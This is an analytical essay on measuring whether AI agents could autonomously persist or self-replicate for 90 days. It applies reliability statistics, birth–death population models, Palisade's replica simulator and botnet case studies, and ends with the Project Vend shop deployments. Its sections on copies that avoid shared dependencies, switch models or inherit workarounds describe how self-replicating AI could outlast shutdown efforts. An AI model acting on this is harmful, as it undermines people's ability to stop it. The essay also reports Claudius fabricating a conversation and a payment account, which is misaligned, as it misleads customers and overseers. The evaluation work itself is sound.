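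Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The model may have seen the original code in training, though Epoch AI also found successes on programs that showed no sign of memorisation. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 had the top score at launch, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

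MirrorCode makes the old argument for ruling out months-long persistence harder to repair, because it shows agents completing projects that would take a human far more than 20 hours. But most of that extra length is human working time, and the gotree run ended the same day or the next. The Decoder reports a much longer run, in which an agent programmed continuously for 19 days on a single task, at a cost of $2,600.

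Nineteen days is about a fifth of 90 days, and far longer than any replication test described above. A run that long can expose internal decay, since the agent has to keep working with its own earlier code and notes. It puts much less outside pressure on the agent, because the program it is copying stays the same throughout.

### Replication in company safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI have also given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties required safeguards to levels of ability, at first made autonomous replication one of the thresholds for ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced that threshold with a checkpoint, which calls for closer evaluation but doesn't trigger stricter safeguards by itself. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework moved replication to a research category, for risks that the company studies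 without setting formal thresholds.

These changes affect what outside evaluators report. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol compares the model with OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but there is no such threshold for replication. If a model's safety documents don't mention replication, nobody may have been required to give a verdict on it, so the omission is not a negative result.

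### What a list of repairs may leave out

Months of upkeep may require abilities that no single task tests. An agent has to notice when something breaks, act without being asked, and keep track of its priorities while doing other work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, so the agent doesn't have to discover that something needs doing or work out what a good result looks like. In Anthropic's example, Claude fixed the crash in two hours, but an engineer had noticed it first.

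There is some evidence that agents do worse without this help. METR's risk assessment found them significantly weaker at strategic judgement than at work whose results are easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the November update, METR staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with figures for real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. None of this measures upkeep directly, but it is a good reason not to assume that agents that succeed on tidy tasks will succeed in general.

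This objection is weaker for noticing faults than for keeping priorities. A simple program could check every hour whether the website is up and wake the agent if it isn't, which turns noticing into another short task. The program would only catch faults that somebody thought to check for, and would miss a service that keeps responding but does the wrong thing. An evaluator can test for that in an afternoon too, by giving the agent a system with a hidden fault and not mentioning it. Priorities are harder to test this way, because whether an agent still pays for its server before spending money on a side project in week nine may depend on what happened in the previous eight weeks.

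Testing an agent on the same faults in three ways could settle much of the disagreement. An evaluator would give the agent 20 faults one at a time with descriptions, then one at a time without descriptions, and finally in a single continuous run without human help. Suppose the agent repairs 98% of the described faults, and one failed repair ends a run. If upkeep is only a series of independent repairs, about 67% of the continuous runs should survive (0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times).

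If about two-thirds survive, short tests are a better guide to persistence than their critics think, at least for faults like these. If only a fifth survive, the list is missing something. A drop that appears when the evaluator stops describing the faults would suggest that the difficulty is in noticing them, which short tests can measure. If the drop appears only in the continuous run, no collection of separate short tests will be enough.

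## Calculate what a failure-free short run says about 90 days

Suppose an agent completes 40 three-hour runs without a failure. If it is equally likely to fail in any hour, this record is consistent with a 90-day survival rate anywhere from almost 0 to 100%. The assumption is also unlikely to hold for real agents, because keys expire and disks fill up at particular times.

### The 3/T rule

The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given survival so far. If it has a constant value λ per hour, the chance of surviving t hours is

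S(t) = e^(−λt)

If the failure rate is constant, the first hour of a new three-hour run is as risky as a fourth hour of the old one would have been. You can therefore add up the hours from separate runs, so forty three-hour runs give T = 120 hours.

Nobody knows λ, but a high value would make a clean record unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value at which T hours without a failure would happen only 5% of the time:

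e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/T = 2.996/T ≈ 3/T

For a failure-free run of 120 hours, the upper limit is 0.025 failures per hour, or one every 40 hours. At that rate, the chance of surviving 90 days (2,160 hours) is e^(−54), which is less than one in a billion trillion. A failure rate of zero also fits the result, so the test is consistent with almost any chance of survival and sets no useful lower limit.

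Doctors use the same rule for operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* that a complication they have never seen in n patients could still have a risk of up to 3/n, if n is above 30. ReliaWiki's *1P-Exponential Data Analysis with No Failures* gives the engineers' version, which is a lower limit on the average time to failure.

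To show with 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 50% chance of surviving 90 days (2,160 hours), the upper limit on λ must be no more than ln(2)/2,160, or 0.00032 per hour. That takes about 9,340 failure-free hours, which is 13 months of running or more than 3,100 three-hour runs.

Five 90-day runs without a failure would also be enough. If the true chance of lasting 90 days were 50%, five clean runs in a row would happen about 3% of the time, and four about 6%. This takes slightly more machine time (10,800 hours) but doesn't require assuming a constant hazard rate, since every run covers the whole period. An evaluator who wants to allow for one failure would need eight runs. The five can run side by side, but if they share a cloud account, one suspension could end them all, so they would provide less evidence than five independent runs.

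The same arithmetic works for the opposite claim. If five agents all fail before day 90, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that an agent's chance of lasting 90 days is below 50%. Showing this can take much less running time, because a run that fails on day 12 doesn't need to continue to day 90.

### The chance of surviving another 90 days

An upper limit on the hazard rate is not a forecast. To get one, an evaluator can start with a prior, meaning a stated belief about λ before the test, and update it on the clean record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, did this for safety-critical software. They began with a uniform prior, under which every value of λ is equally plausible. After T clean hours, the belief about λ has the density T·e^(−λT). Averaging the chance of surviving another s hours over that belief gives

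P(survives another s hours) = ∫ e^(−λs) · T·e^(−λT) dλ = T/(T + s)

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. For 120 clean hours and another 2,160, the chance is 120/2,280, or about 5%.

The formula gives an agent a 50:50 chance of lasting as long again as it already has, so an agent needs 90 days without a failure to have an even chance of completing another 90. The Decoder reported a programming run of 19 days (456 hours). If nothing failed during that run, the formula gives a 17% chance of another 90 days without a failure. That estimate is probably too high, because people are more likely to report runs that lasted.

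The table assumes a constant hazard rate throughout.

| Clean hours | Equivalent in 3-hour runs | Upper limit on failures per hour (95%) | Lower limit on 90-day survival (95%) | Chance of another 90 days, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 40 | 0.025 | practically 0% | 5% |
| 2,160 | 720 | 0.0014 | 5% | 50% |
| 9,340 | about 3,100 | 0.00032 | 50% | 81% |
| 61,400 | about 20,500 | 0.00005 | 90% | 97% |

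The 5% in the first row depends heavily on the prior. Under a uniform prior, a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures an hour is as plausible as one between zero and one, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call the prior "rather unrealistic". They also give a general formula, in which two numbers, a and b, describe the starting belief:

P(survives another s hours) = ((b + T)/(b + T + s))^a

Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives T/(T + s) again. Setting a = 0.5 and b = 0, another common way to represent ignorance, raises the answer for the 40 short runs from 5% to 23%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions when no failure has occurred, and recommends using the information you have. An evaluator who quotes the 5% should therefore also state the prior.

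An evaluator who does have prior information should check how much of the conclusion comes from the test. If a = 0.5 and b = 600, the agent has a 47% chance of surviving 90 days before any testing and a 50% chance after 120 clean hours, so the test added only three percentage points. Littlewood and Strigini found the same effect with larger numbers. For an observer to believe after 1,000 clean hours that a program had an even chance of running for a million hours, the observer had to give it nearly as high a chance at the start.

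### How much testing is too much?

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about aircraft, trains and power stations. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems had prompted their earlier paper.

Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to check such a requirement by testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system may fail with a probability of only one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, its average time to failure must be about 10 billion hours. The first failure would take more than a million years to appear on average with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They concluded that testing could not establish this level of reliability. Having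 several teams write separate versions of the program didn't solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would take just as long.

That conclusion does not apply to AI agents over 90 days. Butler and Finelli call a system ultrareliable if it fails less than once in 10 million hours, while 50% survival over 90 days requires a rate of about once in 3,100 hours. Running five machines for three months is expensive but possible. Stronger claims need far more testing, since showing 90% survival takes 29 clean runs of 90 days, and 99% takes 299. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, similarly argues that measuring the reliability of safety-critical software is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

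Fixing the agent during the test increases the testing time needed. If a run fails and the evaluator repairs the harness, the earlier failure-free hours came from a different system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the fix seems to be a long run in which it causes no failure.

### When the hazard rate changes

Suppose the agent's cloud key expires on day 30 and the agent has no way to renew it. Its hazard rate is zero for 720 hours, and then the agent stops. If the evaluator issues a new key before each three-hour run, the agent can pass 3,100 runs, and the 3/T rule will put its chance of lasting 90 days at 50% or more when the true chance is zero. Adding more runs makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

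If the hazard rate h varies with time, the chance of surviving t hours is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

so it depends on all the hazard that builds up between the start and hour t. Three-hour runs sample the first three hours of 2,160, or 0.14% of the period. Without the constant-rate assumption, 40 clean runs show only that the agent has at least a 93% chance of surviving its first three hours.

Some failures happen mostly at the start, a pattern engineers call infant mortality. An agent that installs the wrong package or mistypes an address will usually fail within the hour, while one that gets through set-up may run for weeks. In such cases, extrapolating from a short test underestimates how long agents can last. If 8 of 40 runs fail in the first half hour and the other 32 finish without failing, a constant failure rate fitted to those results would imply no realistic chance of reaching day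 90, yet all 32 survivors might get there.

Other failures become more likely the longer the agent runs. For example, logs fill the disk, or the agent's notes grow until it can no longer find what it needs in them. A restart may fix these failures, at least for a while, so an evaluator who starts every run afresh is unlikely to see them.

Calendar-driven failures depend on the date, not on how long the agent has been running. When OpenAI shuts down GPT-5, an agent that calls it will lose its model whether the agent started that morning or three months earlier. An expiring key also fails on a set date, which depends on when the key was issued. Restarting the agent won't prevent either failure.

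Even in a very short test, the way the failure rate changes over time can differ between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured hazard rates in a simulated task where the agent had to wait about 20 minutes without eating. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed low and nearly flat in most conditions. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's failures were concentrated in the first two or three minutes. Llama-3.1-8B had an early peak and a second rise from minute 14, which a ten-minute test would have missed. These are small or old models and the minutes were simulated, so these patterns won't carry over to a current agent on a server. But they show that an evaluator can't assume the same pattern for every model.

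Butler and Finelli note that a changing failure rate requires even more testing than a constant one, because the tester has to estimate it at each point in the mission. For each estimate, the tester must put the system into the state it would be in by then. For an agent in week nine, that would mean nine weeks of notes, a partly full disk and keys of the right age.

### The Patriot missile clock

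During the Gulf War, on 25 February 1991, an error that grew the longer the system ran stopped a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, from tracking an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, traced the error to the way the system's computer handled time.

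The computer stored the time since start-up as a whole number of tenths of a second. To predict where a missile would appear next, it converted this count into a number with a fractional part. Each conversion lost a little precision because the computer's registers (temporary stores for calculations) held only 24 bits. The error was proportional to the time since start-up, and it shifted the range gate, the area of sky where the radar looked for the target.

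| Hours since start-up | Error in time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the target was outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The designers had expected a Patriot to operate for only a few hours in one place. A three-hour test would have ended with a shift of about 21 metres, and the system would have passed. It would also have passed 3,100 such tests, because each restart reset the clock to zero. From those results, the 3/T rule would have implied at least an even chance of 90 days without failure, even though the system could not track a Scud after its first day of continuous operation.

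The Army had a warning on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. A 50% shift was enough to lose the target, so if the shift grew steadily, the limit was 20 hours. According to GAO, Army officials did not calculate this limit because they assumed that other users weren't running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They corrected the software, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Army later ran an endurance test to check whether long run times caused other problems.

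A short test could have revealed this fault if the testers had measured the shift as well as checking whether the system still worked. An evaluator can take similar measurements of an agent. If a three-hour run adds 0.25 gigabytes of logs to a disk with 100 gigabytes free, the disk will be full in about 50 days at that rate unless the agent clears it. Engineers call such measurements degradation data, and NIST's online handbook chapter *Assessing Product Reliability* has a section on fitting models to them. The method works only when something gets measurably worse before it fails. A key works perfectly until it expires, so the evaluator has to look up the expiry date instead.

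### Runs that stop before the agent fails

Most replication tests end while the copy is still working. Statisticians call such a run censored, meaning that its lifetime is longer than the time observed by an unknown amount. Palisade's chain of copies, which the experimenters stopped, is an example. Counting that stop as a failure would understate how long the agent can persist, and leaving the run out would discard the hours it survived.

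Suppose an evaluator starts ten runs that are meant to last 90 days. Two fail on day 30. On day 40, the evaluator shuts down four working runs to save money. One of the remaining four fails on day 60, and three reach day 90.

Three of the ten runs reached the end, three failed, and the evaluator stopped the other four. Counting those four as failures gives a survival estimate of 30%, which is too low because some might have reached the end, while counting them as survivors gives 70%, which is too high because some might have failed later. The usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, finds the share of runs still under observation that survived each failure date, then multiplies those shares together. Eight of ten survived day 30 and three of four survived day 60, so the estimate is 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%.

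This works only if runs are stopped for reasons unrelated to how the agent was doing, such as an across-the-board budget cut. If the evaluator stops runs because the agent looks stuck, the stopped runs are the ones that were about to fail, and the estimate will be too high. In METR's 2023 tests, overseers ended runs in which the agent was caught in a loop. A persistence test should count those runs as failures.

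When every run stops at three hours, the Kaplan–Meier curve ends at three hours. To extend it to 90 days, an evaluator has to assume how the hazard rate changes over time.

### Ord's half-life for AI agents

It is tempting to take that shape from METR's data on task success. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. The agent then has a half-life h, equal to its 50% time horizon, and its chance of completing a task that takes a person time t is

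P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Ord suggested that a long task is a series of steps, and that failing any one of them means failing the task. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing each day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, using one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the time horizon at 80% success is about a third of the horizon at 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, it was about a quarter (15 minutes versus 59). *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's account of the data, reports that models' 80% horizons are generally a quarter to a sixth of their 50% horizons, so models did worse on shorter tasks than a half-life implies.

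Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard rate in February 2026. The Weibull distribution adds a second number, k, which determines whether the hazard rate falls (k below 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k above 1). Fits to METR's data gave a k below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted this as evidence that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The Weibull curve fits the data about as well as METR's curve does, but its 99% time horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord therefore considers horizons at such high success rates "deeply uncertain".

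Even the falling rate may be an illusion, as Ord's first paper noted in a footnote. If half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half 2 per hour, success across the whole set falls by 48% between zero and one hour of task length, but only by a further 20% between one and two hours, because most of the remaining successes are on the easier tasks. The hazard seems to fall although it is constant in every task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curve, when it falls gently enough, is compatible with falling, constant and rising hazards within each task.

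Repeated runs of the same task show whether failures cluster on particular tasks. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard, and signs of a rising one for some leading models. This conclusion assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested a version of that assumption by having Qwen3-8B, a small open model, work through chains of simple sums. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only 573 when the same 24 steps began a 48-step chain. The drop appeared again on three new sets of problems, one of them with a second model. On Qwen3-8B, it came mostly from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

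Doing sums is very different from running a server, but the result casts doubt on multiplying success rates from short episodes to predict a long run. An agent that renews a certificate 98% of the time when tested on that task alone may do worse when the renewal is one small part of a long job.

You can't reliably extrapolate from the 40 clean runs to 90 days with any of these values of k. The Weibull formula gives a lower limit on 90-day survival of practically zero with k = 1, 2% with the agents' 0.6, and 43% with the human 0.37. You can't use the runs to choose among these values, because a test without failures contains no information about when failures happen.

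The values from METR's data don't help either, because Ord, like METR, measures tasks in human working time, "not in clock time". Ord's original formula gives an agent with a half-life of 12 hours an 84% chance of correctly doing all the work the small website needs over 90 days, which would take a human three hours. If you put in the 2,160 calendar hours by mistake, you get 180 half-lives and a chance of practically zero.

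The 84% isn't the chance of persisting either, because it covers only the mistakes the agent makes while it works. That leaves idle hours with zero risk, even though the agent's keys are still getting closer to expiry and its server bill is still growing.

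## Account for copies that replace one another

A population of agents can last for months even if no single agent does, as long as the agents make new copies faster than they lose old ones. Suppose each copy lasts ten days on average. If the loss rate is constant, a given copy has about one chance in 8,000 of reaching day 90, so an evaluator who follows single agents for 90 days will see almost all of them fail. But if each copy also makes a new one every three days on average, the population has a good chance of still existing on day 90, and it may be very large.

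Someone could accept that expiring keys and unpaid bills stop individual copies and still object that it doesn't matter if a copy stops in week two, as long as it has already left three replacements. On this view, evaluators should measure copying success, and short replication tests already do.

### Births, losses and extinction

The standard way to describe such a population is a birth–death model. Each copy makes new copies at a rate of b per day and stops at a rate of d per day. If there are N₀ copies at the start, the average number after t days is

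N(t) = N₀ · e^((b − d)t)

so the population grows on average if b is larger than d. In the example, b is 1/3 and d is 1/10. The growth rate is 0.233 per day, which doubles the population about every three days.

A line that starts from one copy can still die out, because that copy may stop before it has made another. Call the probability of this q. The first thing that happens to the copy is either a loss, with probability d/(b + d), or a birth, with probability b/(b + d). After a birth there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out, which has probability q². So

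q = d/(b + d) + (b/(b + d)) · q²

This equation has two solutions, q = 1 and q = d/b. If b is larger than d, the chance of extinction is d/b. Otherwise, extinction is certain. In the example, the line has a 30% chance of dying out. If five copies start independently, the chance that all five lines die out is 0.2%.

The rate b is the number of successes per day, not per attempt, so a population can persist despite many failed attempts. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, put the overall success rate of a full attack by one experimental AI worm at about 37%. (A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer.) If a copy made one such attempt a day and lasted ten days on average, its line would have only a 27% chance of dying out.

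### Palisade's 13,000 replicas

Palisade published a simulator that extrapolates from its copying experiments. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* explains that the simulator chains copies together using the measured copying times and success rates, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. With Claude Opus 4.6's results, it projects about 13,000 replicas in twelve hours. Palisade calls this an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

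You can get almost the same number without removing any copies. If every copy makes one attempt every 45 minutes, there are 16 rounds in twelve hours. With an 81% success rate, one copy becomes 1.81^16, or about 13,300 copies. So the simulator appears to set d to zero, which means every copy runs forever.

The simulator leaves out d, the rate at which copies are lost. This hardly matters over twelve hours, when a loss rate of 10% a day would reduce the total by about 5%, but it matters a great deal if the figure is used as evidence about months. After 24 hours the same arithmetic gives 177 million copies, which would need over 350 million H100 graphics processors, far more than exist, so growth could not continue at that rate. Once the targets run out, the replication rate b falls towards zero and the population depends on d.

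The 81% success rate is a bigger problem even within the twelve hours, because it was Opus's rate and the replicas ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. If each replica copied itself at that model's 19% success rate, 16 rounds would produce about 16 copies. Qwen3.6-27B, at 33%, would produce about 100. To maintain the 81% rate, every copy would need Opus to direct it from Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic could stop them all by cutting off access.

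Refusals also lower b, but these rates leave them out. At the third step of the snapshot experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 327 of 421 runs and produced a working replica in six (1.4%).

### A doubling time of days

Zhou and Freeman, researchers at Anthropic, write that a replicator on household devices might have a "doubling time of days". That is much slower than the doubling time of about 53 minutes implied by Palisade's 13,000 replicas. A population that doubled every three days would grow by only 12% in twelve hours, but about a thousandfold in a month.

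Neither figure was measured in a growing population. Palisade extrapolated from separate attempts, and Zhou and Freeman described a replicator that nobody has built. It is unclear whether their estimate allows for losses. If copying alone doubles the population every three days, and owners unplug or reset 10% of the devices each day, the growth rate falls from 0.231 to 0.131 per day and the population takes over five days to double.

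### One event that stops most copies

The birth–death model assumes that copies stop independently of each other, but real copies usually have the same weights, harness and instructions, and may rely on the same outside services. A single event that affects a shared dependency can stop many copies at once, which is called a common-cause failure. Having more copies protects well against separate failures but poorly against common-cause failures.

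Take a population that doubles every three days, after allowing for ordinary losses. Its growth rate is ln(2)/3 = 0.231 per day. Now suppose that every 30 days, one upstream change stops 99.9% of the copies, leaving one in a thousand. Spread over the month, this costs

ln(1000)/30 = 0.230 per day

which almost exactly cancels the growth. A population of 10,000 would grow to 10.24 million in 30 days, then drop to 10,240.

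The result is very sensitive to the share of copies that each event stops:

| Share stopped every 30 days | Average cost per day | Size after 90 days, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.07 billion times |
| 90% | 0.077 | 1.07 million times |
| 99% | 0.154 | 1,070 times |
| 99.9% | 0.230 | 1.07 times |
| 99.99% | 0.307 | about one-thousandth |

Nobody has measured this share for AI agents. The example uses 99.9% because that nearly balances the growth, but a real event could stop far fewer copies or all of them.

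These are averages, and a small population can do much worse. If one copy grows to 1,024 in the first month and each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving the event, there is a 36% chance that none survives. After three such months, the average population is still slightly above one, but there is about a 61% chance that no copies are left.

The doubling time matters just as much. A population needs about ten doublings to recover from a 99.9% loss, which takes 30 days if it doubles every three days but under nine hours at the rate in Palisade's simulator. A monthly common-cause failure would barely slow the faster population unless the failure stopped every copy or the population had already run out of targets.

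### Which dependencies do copies share?

An upstream change can stop copies that are already running, prevent new ones, or both. A model shutdown stops every copy that calls the model. A broken package, like the Setuptools release in February, may only prevent new copies, in which case the population shrinks at its ordinary loss rate. If 10% of copies were lost each day, 10,000 copies would fall to about one in 90 days.

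Copies that run their own model share fewer dependencies, but they are harder to make. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) compared both kinds of copy on five machines the agent already had full access to. The agent launched a working copy in 93.8% of attempts when the copy could use an existing model server, and in 68.8% when the copy had to run its own model. An evaluator who reports only the higher rate is describing copies that could all stop if one server failed.

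Some agents are much easier to copy than the ones Palisade tested. A post on the Alignment Forum, *personality self replicators*, points out that text files totalling about 50 KB define OpenClaw and similar agents. The weights that Palisade's agents copied were about 119 GB, over two million times as large. An agent made of text files can spread quickly, but it needs a model to run on. If all the copies use one company's model, that company can stop them together, but it would stop fewer of them if they can switch to other companies' models.

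Even without a central server, copies may not be independent, because they can rely on the same services. Shai-Hulud 2.0, an ordinary computer worm that researchers identified in November 2025, spread through npm, the main public registry of JavaScript software. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a count of 796 infected packages with over 20 million combined weekly downloads. The worm had no central command server, but all the infected packages were on npm and the worm sent stolen data out through public GitHub repositories, so the operators of npm and GitHub could act against every copy.

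Air and colleagues saw some variety among their replicas. Without being asked, agents chose different ways to transfer the weights and wrote different start-up scripts, so a change that broke one script might have spared another. This is a reason not to assume that every upstream change would stop nearly all copies. But the weights and the prompt were the same throughout each chain, so a problem with either would affect all the copies.

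### Whether the survivors can adapt

The worked example assumes that each event hits the survivors' descendants as hard as it hit the original population. That is reasonable if the survivors were lucky, for example because their machines were switched off at the time. But suppose one copy in a thousand survived because it had a workaround, which it passed on to its descendants. The next event of the same kind would then stop almost no copies. The population would lose 99.9% of its copies only once rather than three times, and after 90 days it would be about a million times its starting size instead of roughly the same size.

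So the reply to the objection depends heavily on what each copy passes on to the next. There is some reason to think AI agents would be better at this than ordinary malware. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, a nine-billion-parameter model got itself or another model running on eight of nine hardware types, and agents did better when they had notes from earlier agents. An agent that can work out how to use an unfamiliar device might also be able to adapt to a changed interface.

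But if the event removes the model that the copies call, only copies that prepared in advance or use a different model could survive. Upstream changes also differ from month to month. A workaround for an expired certificate won't help when a cloud provider closes accounts, so to adapt, copies have to solve new problems as well as inherit earlier workarounds.

### How two botnets declined

Researchers have measured how some botnets, which are groups of infected machines under somebody's control, grew and shrank. These botnets ran conventional programs, so the figures don't give a loss rate for AI agents, but they can be used to check assumptions about how populations behave over months.

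Mirai infected internet-connected cameras, routers and video recorders in 2016. Rebooting a device removed the infection, so individual copies could be short-lived, yet the population lasted for months. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) found that the population doubled about every 75 minutes at first. At that rate it would have passed ten billion devices in under two days, but it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. It briefly peaked at 600,000 in November and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017, an average net decline of about 2% a day from the peak.

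Mirai is good evidence for the objection, since a test that rebooted one camera would have missed what the botnet could do. It also shows the risk of extrapolating from early growth. Humans did much of the adapting. After Mirai's source code became public, other people wrote new versions, including the one behind the November peak.

Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers from late 2008, declined much more slowly. Defenders took over the internet addresses that it used to fetch instructions, and its creators abandoned it. Six years later nearly a million machines were still infected, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015). Even if ten million machines had been infected at the start, the number would have fallen by a net average of only about 0.1% a day.

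The remaining copies of Conficker were still running but could no longer receive orders. If persistence includes continuing to pursue a task, defenders had stopped almost all of Conficker at once without removing it from any machine. An evaluator who counts surviving AI replicas could similarly mistake a process that still answers queries for an agent that is still working.

An AI population could lose copies faster than Conficker did. Conficker used little of a computer's capacity, while a large model occupies expensive processors that the owner probably wants back. Air and colleagues quote $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. At that price, Palisade's 13,000 simulated replicas would use $65,000 to $104,000 of computing every hour.

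### Measure losses as well as copying success

An evaluator making a claim about a population therefore needs to keep the replicas running after they answer. The ordinary loss rate, d, is the number of separate losses divided by the total time that copies ran. If 50 replicas run for a total of 900 copy-days and nine stop for unrelated reasons, d is about 0.01 per day. The evaluator should also count how many replicas are still doing the task, and include refusals and failed attempts when measuring b.

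A test with many copies can measure the rate of ordinary losses quickly. A thousand copies running for one day provide 24,000 hours of observation, and if none stops, the 3/T rule gives a loss rate below about 0.003 per copy per day. But all the copies run on the same day, so the test has only about one chance in 30 of including an event that happens once a month, however many copies are running.

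Evaluators need to measure shared failures separately. They can list what the copies have in common, disable one dependency at a time on a closed network, and record what share of the copies stop and whether the rest can still reproduce. They should then let the survivors copy themselves and disable the same dependency again. If 99.9% of the copies stop the first time and 99.9% of the descendants stop the second time, the survivors were lucky. If most of the descendants keep working, they have inherited a way around the failure, and the monthly loss in the worked example no longer holds the population back.

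## Run the agent in real time for weeks or months

The most direct way to find out whether an agent can last 90 days is to give it a harmless duty, such as running a shop or a website, and leave it working for 90 days. The evaluator logs every failure and every time a person steps in. Certificates expire, prices move and providers retire models on their own schedules, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess in advance which changes matter.

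The agent's duty has to involve upkeep. In *Agents in the Large*, Dou, Jia and colleagues (2026) distinguish long-horizon tasks from long-lived settings. A long-horizon task ends when the agent meets its one objective. In a long-lived setting, tools, rules and earlier decisions carry over between tasks and can change in the meantime. The 19-day programming run was a long-horizon task, while a website with regular users is a long-lived setting.

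Dou and colleagues also point out that an agent that takes in information only while working on a task can't respond to a change until it disrupts a later task. If the agent runs only when a customer writes, a notice that its model is about to be shut down could sit unread for weeks. A good duty therefore has quiet periods, and the evaluator sends no reminders.

### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, ran an early test of this kind. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers. It kept notes because the shop's full history was too long for its context window.

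Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, and it announced that it would abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. On 31 March it invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. It later returned to normal, but Anthropic never established what caused the episode or how Claudius recovered.

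Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler, and Claudius's email tool could not send real emails. No outside supplier could raise its prices or close the shop's account, so the experiment lacked much of the outside change that a persistence test needs.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) covers the project's second phase, which lasted several months. The operators moved the AI agent Claudius to Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5, improved its tools and instructions, gave it another AI agent as a manager, and added vending machines in New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare.

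Claudius still had to check with a human before buying anything. One employee stopped it from agreeing to an onion contract that a 1958 US law forbids. When staff convinced it that a colleague had become the chief executive, the overseers had to take back control. Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support".

Neither account mentions an upstream change that broke the shop. Most of the changes they describe are improvements the operators made, so Project Vend is better evidence about an agent's judgement over several months than about its ability to keep itself running.

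### Longer deployments in 2026

Andon Labs later gave agents larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In April, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that Luna handled hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while human attendants served customers and restocked the shelves. In mid-September, nearly five months later, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop without customers that was losing money fast. Schäfer also reported losses in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, but wrote that the employees were satisfied.

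Luna had therefore been in charge for well over 90 days, but with human help. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day, most of them made without human input. When a tool breaks, though, the agent asks "the Board". Upstream changes often break tools, so a persistence test needs to find out whether the agent can repair them without human help.

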